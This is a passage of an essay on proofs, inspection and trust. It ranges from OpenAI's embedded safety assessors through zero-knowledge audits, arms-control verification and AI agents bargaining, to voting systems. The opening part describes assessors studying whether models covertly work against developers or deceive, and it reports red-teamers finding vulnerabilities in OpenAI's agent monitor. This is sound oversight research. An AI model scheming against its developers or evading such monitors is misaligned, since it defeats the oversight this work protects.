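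OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ considerably. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the limits |
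|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact evidence behind the conclusions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | One training run; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
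| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's pilot was due to start in early December. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

The limits on conversations may matter most. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, adds that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator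 has overlooked. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now hesitate to talk to an assessor. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said that Altman had overpromised and that the company wants to abandon his promise quietly.

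OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved. Those are fair points about a first attempt, but the pilot still isn't what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, objecting that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Mother Jones isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But the published terms largely support this objection, although less so for METR, which can set its own priorities within the training run.

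### Taking the evaluator's word

Limited disclosure reduces the number of people who could misuse a record. The operator still has to trust the people who see it, and everyone else has to rely on their account of what they saw. This may suit the hospital. An auditor who could lose their licence is easier to trust with a supplier's quotes than a funder that will negotiate with the hospital again next year, and the funder can ask about the auditor's reputation. Patients benefit too, because fewer people read about their illnesses, although they still have no say in who does.

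The public is in a weaker position because it can't choose the evaluator and often can't see the evidence. Evaluators can partly remedy this by reporting on what the public version leaves out. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the public version's redactions in its published review. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can therefore rely on the redacted report almost as much as on the full one, but only if they trust METR.

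Such statements cover only what the evaluator looked into. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns another Anthropic report, from February 2026. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions, but the report relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which it only summarised. Readers may not notice that a summary leaves something out, as they would with a visible redaction. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the unpublished material out.

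The organisations assessing OpenAI have negotiated the right to describe the limits of their reviews, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These rights make it harder for a company to present a narrow review as a broad one, but they don't let readers check the findings, and the committee belongs to the organisation under review.

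Narrow access can still produce unwelcome results. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Their task was well defined, though. An operator that fixes the questions, documents and interviewees in advance makes unexpected discoveries less likely, but still reveals the record to the people it lets in. A proof may answer such fixed questions while revealing less.

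### Could a proof satisfy a legal duty?

Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, propose audits in which the auditor receives proofs instead of records. They call their framework ZKMLOps, after MLOps, the engineering work of building, deploying and maintaining machine-learning systems. In their main example, an auditor wants to know whether a bank calculates its credit scores with the model it declared. The audit has four steps:

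1. After the auditor's request, the bank's engineers write down the purpose of the audit, the part of the system it concerns and the proof method. The bank's software then prepares the keys for making and checking proofs.
2. The bank gives the auditor the checking key.
3. It runs the model on the approved data and produces a proof that the scores are correct.
4. The auditor's software checks the proof and returns "compliant" or "non compliant". If the bank passes, the auditor issues a certificate.

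The auditor never sees the model's weights. This kind of audit is already practical for small models. With ezkl, the software Scaramuzza and colleagues chose for the bank, a proof took half a second for a very simple neural network and 66 seconds for LeNet-5, an old network that recognises handwritten digits. Checking the larger proof took a tenth of a second. Proving times vary widely between methods. One alternative took a third of a second for LeNet-5, while another took 43 minutes for a smaller network. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model. Proofs about training require even more computation. Policharla reports an overhead of roughly 4,000 times for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model.

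Whether the certificate would satisfy a regulator depends on the wording of the duty. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must give an authority, on request, the information it needs to demonstrate that the system complies. A proof could reasonably form part of that information. But the Act separately requires the developer to give access to the logs, which a proof doesn't provide. This matters because the logs are also meant to help people identify risks after a system's release, including risks that nobody listed when they wrote the rules. The bank in the paper is an illustration, so it doesn't show that any regulator would accept a proof in place of records.

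Proofs could still reduce how often a regulator needs the records. Authorities may request only what they strictly need, so a regulator that wants to know only whether the bank used its approved model could ask for a proof first. It could then demand the logs if the proof failed or something else aroused suspicion.

The auditor would have to close two loopholes. First, the bank could supply a checking key for the wrong model, just as a provider could publish the wrong fingerprint. To prevent this, an inspector could examine the model once in a sealed environment and generate the checking key there. Someone outside the bank would then have seen the model, but the routine checks would need only proofs. Second, the proofs might not cover the scores that customers actually receive, because the bank could use the approved model only for the scores it expected to prove. Scaramuzza and colleagues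 recall that Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to recognise laboratory tests and change their emissions accordingly. To prevent such selective use, the bank could commit to every score it issues and then prove a random selection.

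## Proof and disclosure between rivals

An auditor who examines a bank's credit model may be careless or biased, but gains nothing if the bank fails. A competing firm or a hostile state does gain from the other side's weaknesses, so exposing them to it is a strategic loss. A party that opens its records to a rival may regret it even if it kept every term of the agreement. Negotiators have dealt with this problem longest in arms control.

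### When inspection helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on arms races when an agreement would leave both sides better off. They argue that an inspection thorough enough to show compliance can also reveal what an attacker needs. For example, inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. The more common explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but inspectors could catch cheats.

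In their model, one state could secretly arm and the other wants to check that it doesn't. Let $\tau$ be the probability that the inspecting state detects cheating. It must be high enough to deter the first state from arming, which sets a minimum, $\tau_{\min}$. But more openness also tells the inspecting state more about how to win a war. Above some level, $\tau_{\max}$, it would rather use that knowledge than keep the agreement. If the inspecting state can't see enough from outside, through spies and satellites, an agreement is possible only when

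$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau_{\max}.$$

A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this can fail. Suppose the first state gains 30 points if it arms secretly and succeeds, and loses 20 if the other side finds out. It has no incentive to cheat if $20\tau \ge 30(1-\tau)$, so $\tau$ must be at least 0.6. The inspecting state gains 10 points from keeping the agreement and $25\tau$ from an attack that uses what its inspectors learned. It has no incentive to attack as long as $\tau$ is at most 0.4, so no level of inspection meets both conditions. If better procedures reduce the value of what the inspectors learn to $12\tau$, the upper limit rises to about 0.83, and any level between 0.6 and 0.83 meets both conditions.

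If inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, some agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would do no better than it would without an agreement, and both sides save the cost of the arms race while the agreement lasts. Proof is therefore attractive to rivals, because it is meant to raise $\tau$ without giving the other side anything it could use in an attack.

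#### Iraq, warships and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To verify that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programmes, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding them. But he lived in the palaces, the same office organised his bodyguards, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996.

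In the simple model of disclosure costs, an observer knows those costs and can therefore draw the right conclusion from silence. American officials largely failed to see how dangerous inspections were for Saddam, so they misread his refusal.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count the hulls without inspections. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on aircraft would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how little war material it had, a shortage the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

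The United States and the Soviet Union managed to agree on limited disclosure during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, but then realised that it couldn't accept such visits to its own factories. For the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators devised a sensor for a single production site that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides came to consider the remaining risks acceptable.

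There is convincing evidence that officials worried about this trade-off, but it is less clear how often the trade-off alone prevented an agreement. Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they cover account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures how much those races cost, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Domestic politics also matters. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make an agreement possible.

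States could instead appoint a neutral inspector who reports only whether each side complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to report violations and keep everything else secret. The United States infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, which shows why a state might doubt that an inspector would keep its secrets.

### Testing a warhead without measuring it

Past nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia relied mostly on counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are hard to hide. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage or warheads that a state has promised to dismantle. An inspector would have to confirm that an object in a sealed container is a real warhead, without learning how to build one.

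One approach is to measure the warhead with a machine that shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain why neither side can easily trust such a machine. The host, the state that owns the warhead, must be sure the machine doesn't leak what it measures. The host probably keeps the machine between inspections, so the inspector also needs assurance that the host hasn't rigged it.

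The two sides must also decide what the machine should check. If it only confirms a few properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, the host knows which fakes will pass, which is another instance of the specification gap. A stricter test compares each object with a reference warhead, but it must do so without revealing the reference.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording an image of either. It uses detectors filled with tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors contain no electronics, so there is no software for either side to tamper with.

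1. The two sides agree on the number of bubbles each detector should show if nothing stands in the neutron beam. In the computer simulations, this number was 5,000.
2. In private, the host works out how many bubbles the reference warhead would produce in each detector. It then preloads the detector with the complement, the number that is missing from 5,000.
3. The host presents one set of preloaded detectors for each object, and the inspector decides at random which set to use with the reference and which with the object under test.
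4. The beam passes through each object and adds its bubbles to those already in the detectors.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the two objects are the same, every detector shows about 5,000.

The following figures, which are invented, show three detectors behind a genuine warhead and a fake:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded bubbles | 1,800 | 2,900 | 500 |
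| Added by the genuine warhead | 3,200 | 2,100 | 4,500 |
| Total for the genuine warhead | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Added by the fake | 3,200 | 2,600 | 4,500 |
| Total for the fake | 5,000 | 5,500 | 5,000 |

The fake lets too many neutrons through to the second detector. The totals for the genuine warhead are flat and contain no trace of its shape. The inspector could have produced the same flat picture alone by firing the beam at the detectors with nothing in the way. This is the same as the simulator argument in a digital zero-knowledge proof.

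#### Why the noise matters

Real counts vary by chance, typically by the square root of the average, so a count averaging 5,000 varies by about 71. If the host could preload exactly 500 bubbles, only the 4,500 from the beam would vary, by about 67. In the second detector, only the 2,100 from the beam would vary, by about 46. After many repetitions, the inspector could work out the warhead's profile from how much each detector's total fluctuated.

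The host therefore preloads the detectors with a neutron source, so that the preloaded count also varies by chance. The total count in every detector then varies as much as an ordinary count of 5,000 would, whatever the warhead looks like.

#### Why a matching fake fails

The host could try to pass off a fake by preloading one set of detectors to match it. The inspector's random choice in step 3 prevents this. With one reference and one fake, the inspector has an even chance of using the false set on the reference, and then both pictures come out wrong. The host therefore gets away with it half the time in one round, but in five rounds only with probability

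$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{32},$$

or about 3%. The presentation slides of Glaser (2015) accordingly give the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

A host that cheats also risks exposing its secrets, because an uneven picture reveals something about the objects. An honest host runs the same risk if it preloads the detectors incorrectly.

#### A trial with metal cubes

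Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory reported a physical trial in 2016. They used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead, arranged them under a cover, and put seven preloaded detectors behind them. They exposed each arrangement ten times and added the counts, with a target of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

The totals were flat, within the expected noise, for an arrangement identical to the reference. The researchers then tried four fakes. In the first, they swapped the arrangement from left to right, and in the next two they added or removed a steel cube. The odds were less than one in a quadrillion that a genuine item would give readings as uneven as any of these.

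The fourth fake had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and was harder to detect. A genuine item would give readings as uneven as this fake's about 1.3% of the time. If the two sides had agreed to reject any item with readings that uneven, an inspector who tested 200 genuine warheads would wrongly reject two or three. Repeating the test on those would settle most cases, but the two sides would have to agree on the rule beforehand.

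The trial, which involved no plutonium, shows that the method works on simple objects from one direction and at one neutron energy. Princeton University (2016) listed several open questions, including whether anyone can safely fire neutrons at a real warhead and how the inspector can trust detectors that the host has preloaded in secret.

A more basic limit is that the test shows only that an object matches the reference. If the reference is a dummy, every identical dummy passes. This is the same source gap as with the bank's figures. The usual suggestion is to let the inspector take the reference from a deployed missile of their choice, since a state is unlikely to deploy missiles with dummy warheads. Someone then has to guard that warhead until the test. The test also can't reveal warheads the host never declared, so a treaty would still need inspectors to look for them.

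### Agents that reveal secrets only to committed partners

When AI agents bargain for rival parties, each may hold information that would help them reach an agreement if disclosed, but could also be used against the party that disclosed it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second does, and could prove it by inviting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences.

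In an invented example, two countries dispute territory worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by going to war, whoever wins. A strong second country would win with a probability of 60%, so war is worth 50 to it and 30 to the first country. A weak one would win 20% of the time, so war is worth 10 to it. If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, it offers land worth 10 points. A strong country rejects this and they fight, although a split of 60 to 40 in its favour would have left each side 10 points better off than war did.

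The weak point is in one of two places. If the first country attacks the right one, it gains 10 points and the second loses 30. If it attacks the wrong one, it loses 15. Guessing would lose it 2.5 points on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would know where to strike. The second country, if strong, would therefore lose 30 points by proving its strength, and it prefers to fight. Unravelling fails here because the inspection that proves the army is strong also reveals the weak point.

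DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional on a commitment. Each country hands its decisions to a program, and the programs can examine each other before either reveals anything. The second country's program discloses its secrets only if the first country's program will accept the 60–40 split and not attack the weak point, so the first country can't learn the secrets by submitting a program that would attack.

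DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any achievable outcome in which each party expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. These outcomes include ones with no waste, such as the peaceful split.

"I'll reveal my secret if you reveal yours" can leave both sides waiting forever. If each program simulates the other to see what it will do, the simulated program starts a simulation of its own, and so on without end. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore let each program cooperate without checking on rare occasions, with probability $\varepsilon$. A shared random signal makes the programs do this at the same moment, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. The price is that someone can exploit those occasions. If $u$ is the highest payoff anyone can get, a cheat gains at most

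$$u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right).$$

With a highest payoff of 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 2 points.

#### How binding is the commitment?

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the inspecting state can't credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that parties can bind themselves to such a promise, so their agents can agree where states often can't. They acknowledge that neither AI systems nor human institutions can currently bind themselves in this way.

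The countries would first have to show that the programs they exchanged really make their decisions. An attestation might help, but a program can't stop a general who has read its output from ordering an attack. The solution seems more plausible for payments or access to data, which software can control directly.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises another objection, that agents may have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping secrets in a separate part of the program, or letting copies of the agents meet in a sealed computing environment that erases everything if one of them tries to leak information. The sealed environment resembles the arrangement for selling inventions that avoids Arrow's paradox.

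In this example, a proof might make the commitment unnecessary. If the second country could prove that its army is strong without showing where its defences are weak, it would have no reason to hide its strength. This works only if the country can separate the two facts, but an army's strength may depend on exactly where it is stationed.

### From suppliers to ARIA's test economy

The supplier and manufacturer in CCTI's example could each profit from the other's secrets, even though they aren't enemies. The manufacturer could work out the lowest price the supplier would accept if it saw the supplier's accounts, and the supplier could charge more if it knew how urgently the manufacturer needed the part. The supplier also wants to know that the manufacturer is serious about buying, and the manufacturer wants to know that it will get what the supplier promised.

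CCTI announced its launch on 9 November 2026, with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA. It plans to combine attestations that tie data to its source with proofs of conclusions drawn from the data, without disclosing the data itself. For instance, a bank might sign a supplier's balances, and the supplier could then prove that it has enough cash for six months.

CCTI hypothesizes that such proofs will let agents reach agreements that humans, or AI without cryptography, would not reach. The theory gives some reason to expect this, because more parties should disclose evidence when it is easier and safer to provide. But negotiations also fail for reasons that proofs don't address. The supplier can prove that it delivered on time last year, but not that it will next year, and a manufacturer with perfect information may still offer too little. A fair test would have the same agents negotiate the same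 deals with and without proofs, and compare how often they agree and whether the agreements hold.

CCTI is part of ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, which has a budget of nearly £50 million. In the programme's thesis, ARIA imagines many agents, each holding its users' private information and pursuing its own goals. ARIA lists credible commitments among the abilities that could give agents an advantage over people. One example is verifiable forgetting, in which a borrower shows a lender their financial history and gets proof that the lender deleted it after deciding on the loan. This would be very useful between rivals, but it's hard to see how anyone could prove that no person had looked at the data and remembered it.

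ARIA considers secure hardware practical today for low-stakes dealings. For higher stakes, it would use cryptography if the calculation is light enough or the parties can accept a slow one.

The programme funds tools, basic research and an Arena for testing them. ARIA says agents in the Arena will run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Other teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The Arena is due to open in early 2027 and could provide better evidence than a simulation in which a system's designers also choose the attacks.

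### Agreements to limit AI development

Some researchers want states or companies to agree to slow down or limit the development of advanced AI. Each side would fear that the other was secretly continuing, but would also fear inspections, because a data centre that trains a leading model contains what a competitor most wants to copy. Coe and Vaynman don't discuss AI, but it has both of the features they identify as making this trade-off between verification and secrecy severe: civilian and restricted activities look alike, and other secrets are kept in the same place.

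Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses and that states don't want to give up the civilian ones. Chips that run a model for customers can also train a new one, so they are dual-use, like the aircraft factories of the 1930s. The largest data centres are more like battleships, because they are slow to build and satellites can photograph them. A rival could therefore watch a site's construction from outside but would need cooperation to learn what the site was used for.

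How much a proof could contribute depends on the condition:

| Agreed condition | What a proof or attestation could show | What would need inspection or outside monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| A company serves only a model that has passed certain tests | The replies that someone checks came from that model | Whether other machines serve a different model |
| No training run uses more than an agreed amount of computing | The recorded work of the declared chips stayed below the limit | Whether there are undeclared chips, and whether the records cover all the work |
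| Nobody builds a data centre above a certain size | Almost nothing | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales and visits |
| Nobody researches certain methods | Almost nothing | Interviews, visits and reports from staff |

The first condition is closest to being practical. FlashProve can already show that a large model produced a particular reply, but only for short texts and with a lot of computation.

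For the second condition, a full proof of a large training run is far from feasible. A developer could instead commit to the record of its training, and an inspector could pick random segments of the run to repeat in a sealed environment. Alternatively, the chips could count their own operations and sign the result, but both sides would then have to trust whoever made them. That is awkward if one side's companies design the chips.

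A hidden data centre would defeat both methods. Suppose the limit is $10^{25}$ operations for a training run. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do, might reach 40% of that in practice. With 10,000 such chips, the limit would last

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \text{ million seconds},$$

or about 29 days. A yearly inspection could easily miss this. With 1,000 chips it would take most of a year, so the number of unaccounted chips determines how often inspectors need to look. The parties would also have to define a training run carefully. Otherwise, a developer could train a model in two stages, each just below the limit, as the purchasing agent did when it split its order.

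Proposals from 2025 combine several kinds of evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the computing used for training, track AI chips, verify what the chips are doing, and ban some research. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist, and that new training methods could weaken the limits.

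*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A state would have to defeat several at once to cheat. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attacks.

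A ban on research would be the hardest to check. A promising new training method may fit in a few pages of notes, and small experiments need few chips. Inspectors would have to question researchers and read their files, which would come close to revealing all of a company's plans to its rivals. Whistleblowers expose less because they can report a violation without handing over everything else, but their employers have a strong incentive to identify them.

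## Whether proof creates trust or removes the need for it

Rival states want proof because they don't trust each other. Some advocates of cryptographic proof make a broader claim, that mathematics can replace trust in dealings with AI agents generally. American Express' *Trust Without Disclosure* (2026) describes this as "shifting the basis of trust from assertion to proof", but also suggests that proofs could help build trust in agents, which is a different claim. If the hospital's proof builds trust, the funder trusts the hospital more as a result, whereas if it replaces trust, the funder can distrust the hospital and still know that the agent stayed under €50,000.

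### What is left to trust

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier gives a first approximation of trust: relying on others' good will, accepting that they could harm you but not expecting them to. Customers who no longer trust a shop after someone poisoned its food may still buy there because they rely on the owner's wish to protect his profits, but Baier doesn't count that reliance as trust.

On this view, a proof removes the need for trust on the points it proves. If the funder can check the total itself, the hospital cannot deceive it about the total. In her 1991 Tanner Lectures, Baier calls trust an alternative to vigilance, and a funder that checks every condition every month is being vigilant.

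But the funder is trusting the hospital with far more than the three conditions cover. Baier thinks that trusting someone with something usually means giving them some discretion over how they look after it. That discretion is useful, but it also lets them pass off harm as honest judgement. She recalls village postmen who read her postcards. They could have blackmailed her, but they also knew where to deliver her mail when she moved. The purchasing agent has discretion over what to buy, when, and from which approved supplier, and the twelve payments of €990 fell within it. The funder also risks losing money until the end of the month, because a proof can reveal an overspend but can't recover the money.

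Baier's account suggests caution about treating successful checks as a basis for trust, because she thinks that people who behave well only because they fear being caught give others good reason to stop trusting them. After two years of valid proofs, the funder may feel ready to let the hospital operate without checks. But a hospital that knew the funder would check every total has shown only that it behaves well when someone is checking. The funder would learn more if the hospital reported a mistake that no condition covered.

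### Placing trust well

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) says, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." But she thinks all guarantees are incomplete. Auditors check companies and the police investigate crimes, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the auditors and the police. She therefore thinks the aim is to trust the right people about the right things.

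O'Neill's later lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* adds that trust is valuable to those who give it only if it is well placed. Investors lost fortunes because they trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents exposed children to measles because they mistrusted a vaccine. By this standard, it matters less that the hospital's proof makes the funder confident than that the funder would have been less confident if the agent had overspent. A sound proof does well on this test because a false claim almost never passes, whereas a reassuring badge on the hospital's website would look the same whether or not the agent had overspent.

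O'Neill doubts that more transparency produces well-placed trust. Large amounts of unsorted information can confuse people, which is a separate problem from the invented reasons in Nguyen's objection. In her view, the enemy of trust is deception rather than secrecy. Patients have long trusted doctors who keep their secrets. O'Neill was writing about exam results and hospital targets, but her distinction fits zero-knowledge proofs well because they prevent a particular lie and keep everything else secret. She also says that we place trust well when we can trace a specific claim to its source and run some checks on it, and a signed proof of one condition comes closer to this than a log with 1,200 entries.

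Her historical evidence is weaker. She points out that the public reported less trust in institutions as those institutions became more accountable, but many other things changed over the same decades. She also warns that polls are a poor guide to whom people really trust, because those who say they mistrust hospital consultants still want their operations.

A defender of disclosure can also reply that secrecy is harmless only if the observer knows which lies to look for, and the Hugging Face reviewers at first did not.

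### Are checked conditions enough for machines?

Whether proof creates trust may seem irrelevant for software. An agent has no good will towards the funder, or none that anyone can establish, so on Baier's definition the funder can't trust it anyway. The funder needs to know only that the agent stayed within its limits. Kroll argued in 2016 that a computer system can be much easier to review than a team of bureaucrats, if its designers plan for review.

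Baier's example of a man who has told his bank to send someone the same flowers every birthday suggests a reply. He is perfectly dependable, but only a sarcastic person would say they trusted him to remember. Baier distinguishes this mechanical dependability from the trustworthiness of people who use their judgement. The hospital could have bought its gloves by standing order, but it uses an agent to decide what to do when a supplier runs out or a ward suddenly fills up, because conditions written in advance can't cover every such decision.

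Those who think checked conditions are enough can accept this and still deny that the funder must trust the agent. The funder can leave concerns about the agent's judgement to the hospital and rely on the hospital's wish to receive another grant. That seems right about the agent, but it leaves open whether the funder must trust the people who wrote the conditions and built the software that checks them.

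### Whom the funder still relies on

Suppose a finance officer at the funder opens the hospital's file, and her computer displays a message that all three conditions held.

She relies first on whoever wrote the conditions. If that person defined spending as payments made during the month, the agent could order €20,000 of equipment on credit and the total would not change until the bill came due.

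Next, she relies on the programmer. A checking program that accepts everything would show her the same message as one that works. She can catch the crudest fraud by testing whether the program rejects a proof she knows is false, but this test would miss subtler faults. For those, she depends on the people who reviewed the code, and experts missed the flaw in Zcash for four years.

She also relies on whoever holds the keys. A thief with the bank's signing key could sign false amounts, and someone with the software developer's key could send her a rigged update. Kroll suggests keeping keys in a special device, which is easier to examine than a whole computer system. If the proof system needs a trusted setup, she also relies on the people who create its secret numbers. Several people can create them together, and American Express explains that the setup is then secure as long as one of them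 is honest and destroys their part.

A colleague who reads the full log relies on a different set of people:

| Who | If the funder accepts the proof | If the funder reads the record |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the conditions | The funder relies on them almost completely, because it sees nothing else | The funder relies on them less, because a reader can notice other problems |
| Programmers and reviewers of the proof software | The funder relies on them | They matter little, because a simple program can check the hashes |
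| Holders of the bank's signing key | The funder relies on them for the amounts | The funder relies on them if it compares the log with a signed bank statement |
| Hospital staff who run the logging | The funder relies on them, especially for condition (c) | The funder relies on them too, though a reader may spot gaps |
| People or AI systems that interpret the entries | The funder doesn't need them | The funder relies on them |
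| Staff at the funder who can open the log | They have no log to misuse | The hospital, its patients and its suppliers rely on them |

The proof changes which people the funder has to trust, but doesn't clearly reduce their number. The programmers and reviewers have probably never heard of the hospital and gain nothing if it overspends, whereas the people who explain the log's entries may work there. But a programmer's mistake can affect every funder that uses the software, while a careless reader misjudges only one log.

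### The German voting machine judgment

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) raised the same concern about voting computers, where one software error could affect every machine. According to the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines*, German law allowed such machines through the 2005 federal election. The machines displayed a message that the vote had been registered, but voters couldn't check what had been stored. The finance officer's message leaves her in a similar position.

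The court held that every citizen must be able to check the central steps of an election reliably, "without any special prior technical knowledge". Official tests of sample machines, secure storage and criminal penalties for fraud couldn't make up for the lack of such a check. Even publishing the source code would contribute little, because only specialists can assess it. The judgment therefore counts against relying on full disclosure as much as against relying on expert certification. A machine that also printed each vote on paper would be acceptable, because voters could check the paper before casting their vote and officials could count it later. The court left open whether other techniques would also be acceptable, and it let the election result stand.

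The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that a person with brief training could swap a machine's memory chip in under five minutes. The club welcomed the judgment as the end of a "culture of expertism" and considered it in practice a ban on voting computers.

The court based its requirement on democracy. Citizens hand power to a parliament, so they must be able to check for themselves that this was done correctly. That reasoning is less relevant to a funder, which hands over only money, can refuse to sign the contract, and can hire a cryptographer. It would be more relevant if a public authority let an agent decide who receives a benefit. Even for elections, the court required checks only of the essential steps and accepted exceptions such as postal voting.

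### Relying on a check one can't follow

People often have good reason to rely on things they can't check. A patient may accept an operation because a surgeon recommends it, although, as O'Neill points out, the patient then already trusts the surgeon. It helps if people can choose their own adviser, and a proof gives them more choice than a log. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021) calls a property of an election universally verifiable if any observer can check it alone for the whole election. The hospital could publish its proofs without exposing any quotes, so the finance officer could ask a university, a newspaper and the hospital's fiercest critic to check them, whereas she could show the log to very few people.

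This works only if some competent people really do check. An election in the Australian state of Victoria in 2014 shows how few may be enough. *vVote*, an electronic system, gave voters a printed receipt with their preferences in scrambled order, which they could look up on a website. *Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (2015) reports about 150 lookups, roughly 13% of the electronic votes. The closest race had a margin of 41 votes, so a cheat would have had to alter at least 21 to change the winner. Each altered vote had an 86.6% chance that nobody would look it up, so the probability that all 21 escaped was

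$$0.866^{21} \approx 0.049.$$

The few who checked therefore had about a 95% chance of discovering such a fraud for everyone. The calculation assumes that the cheat couldn't predict who would check, and that anyone who checked a wrong receipt would notice the error and complain.

The same study surveyed people who had voted in London, and more than half wrongly believed that someone who saw their receipt could tell how they had voted. Only a quarter of those who worried about electronic voting made this mistake, but the survey found no sign that worried voters checked more often. Trust in the system was strongly linked to how pleasant it was to use. This is the kind of trust O'Neill warns about, because a rigged machine can be just as pleasant to use.

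#### Experiments with verifiable voting

Some people can't complete the check. *Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems* (Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, 2014) tested Helios, Prêt à Voter and Scantegrity II and found that participants successfully cast only 58% of ballots. *From Error to Error*, also by Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues, reports that participants failed to verify their vote 53% of the time, most often because they had never managed to cast one. Many Helios users encrypted their vote but didn't log in to submit it, while the usual mistake with the other two systems was not scanning the completed ballot.

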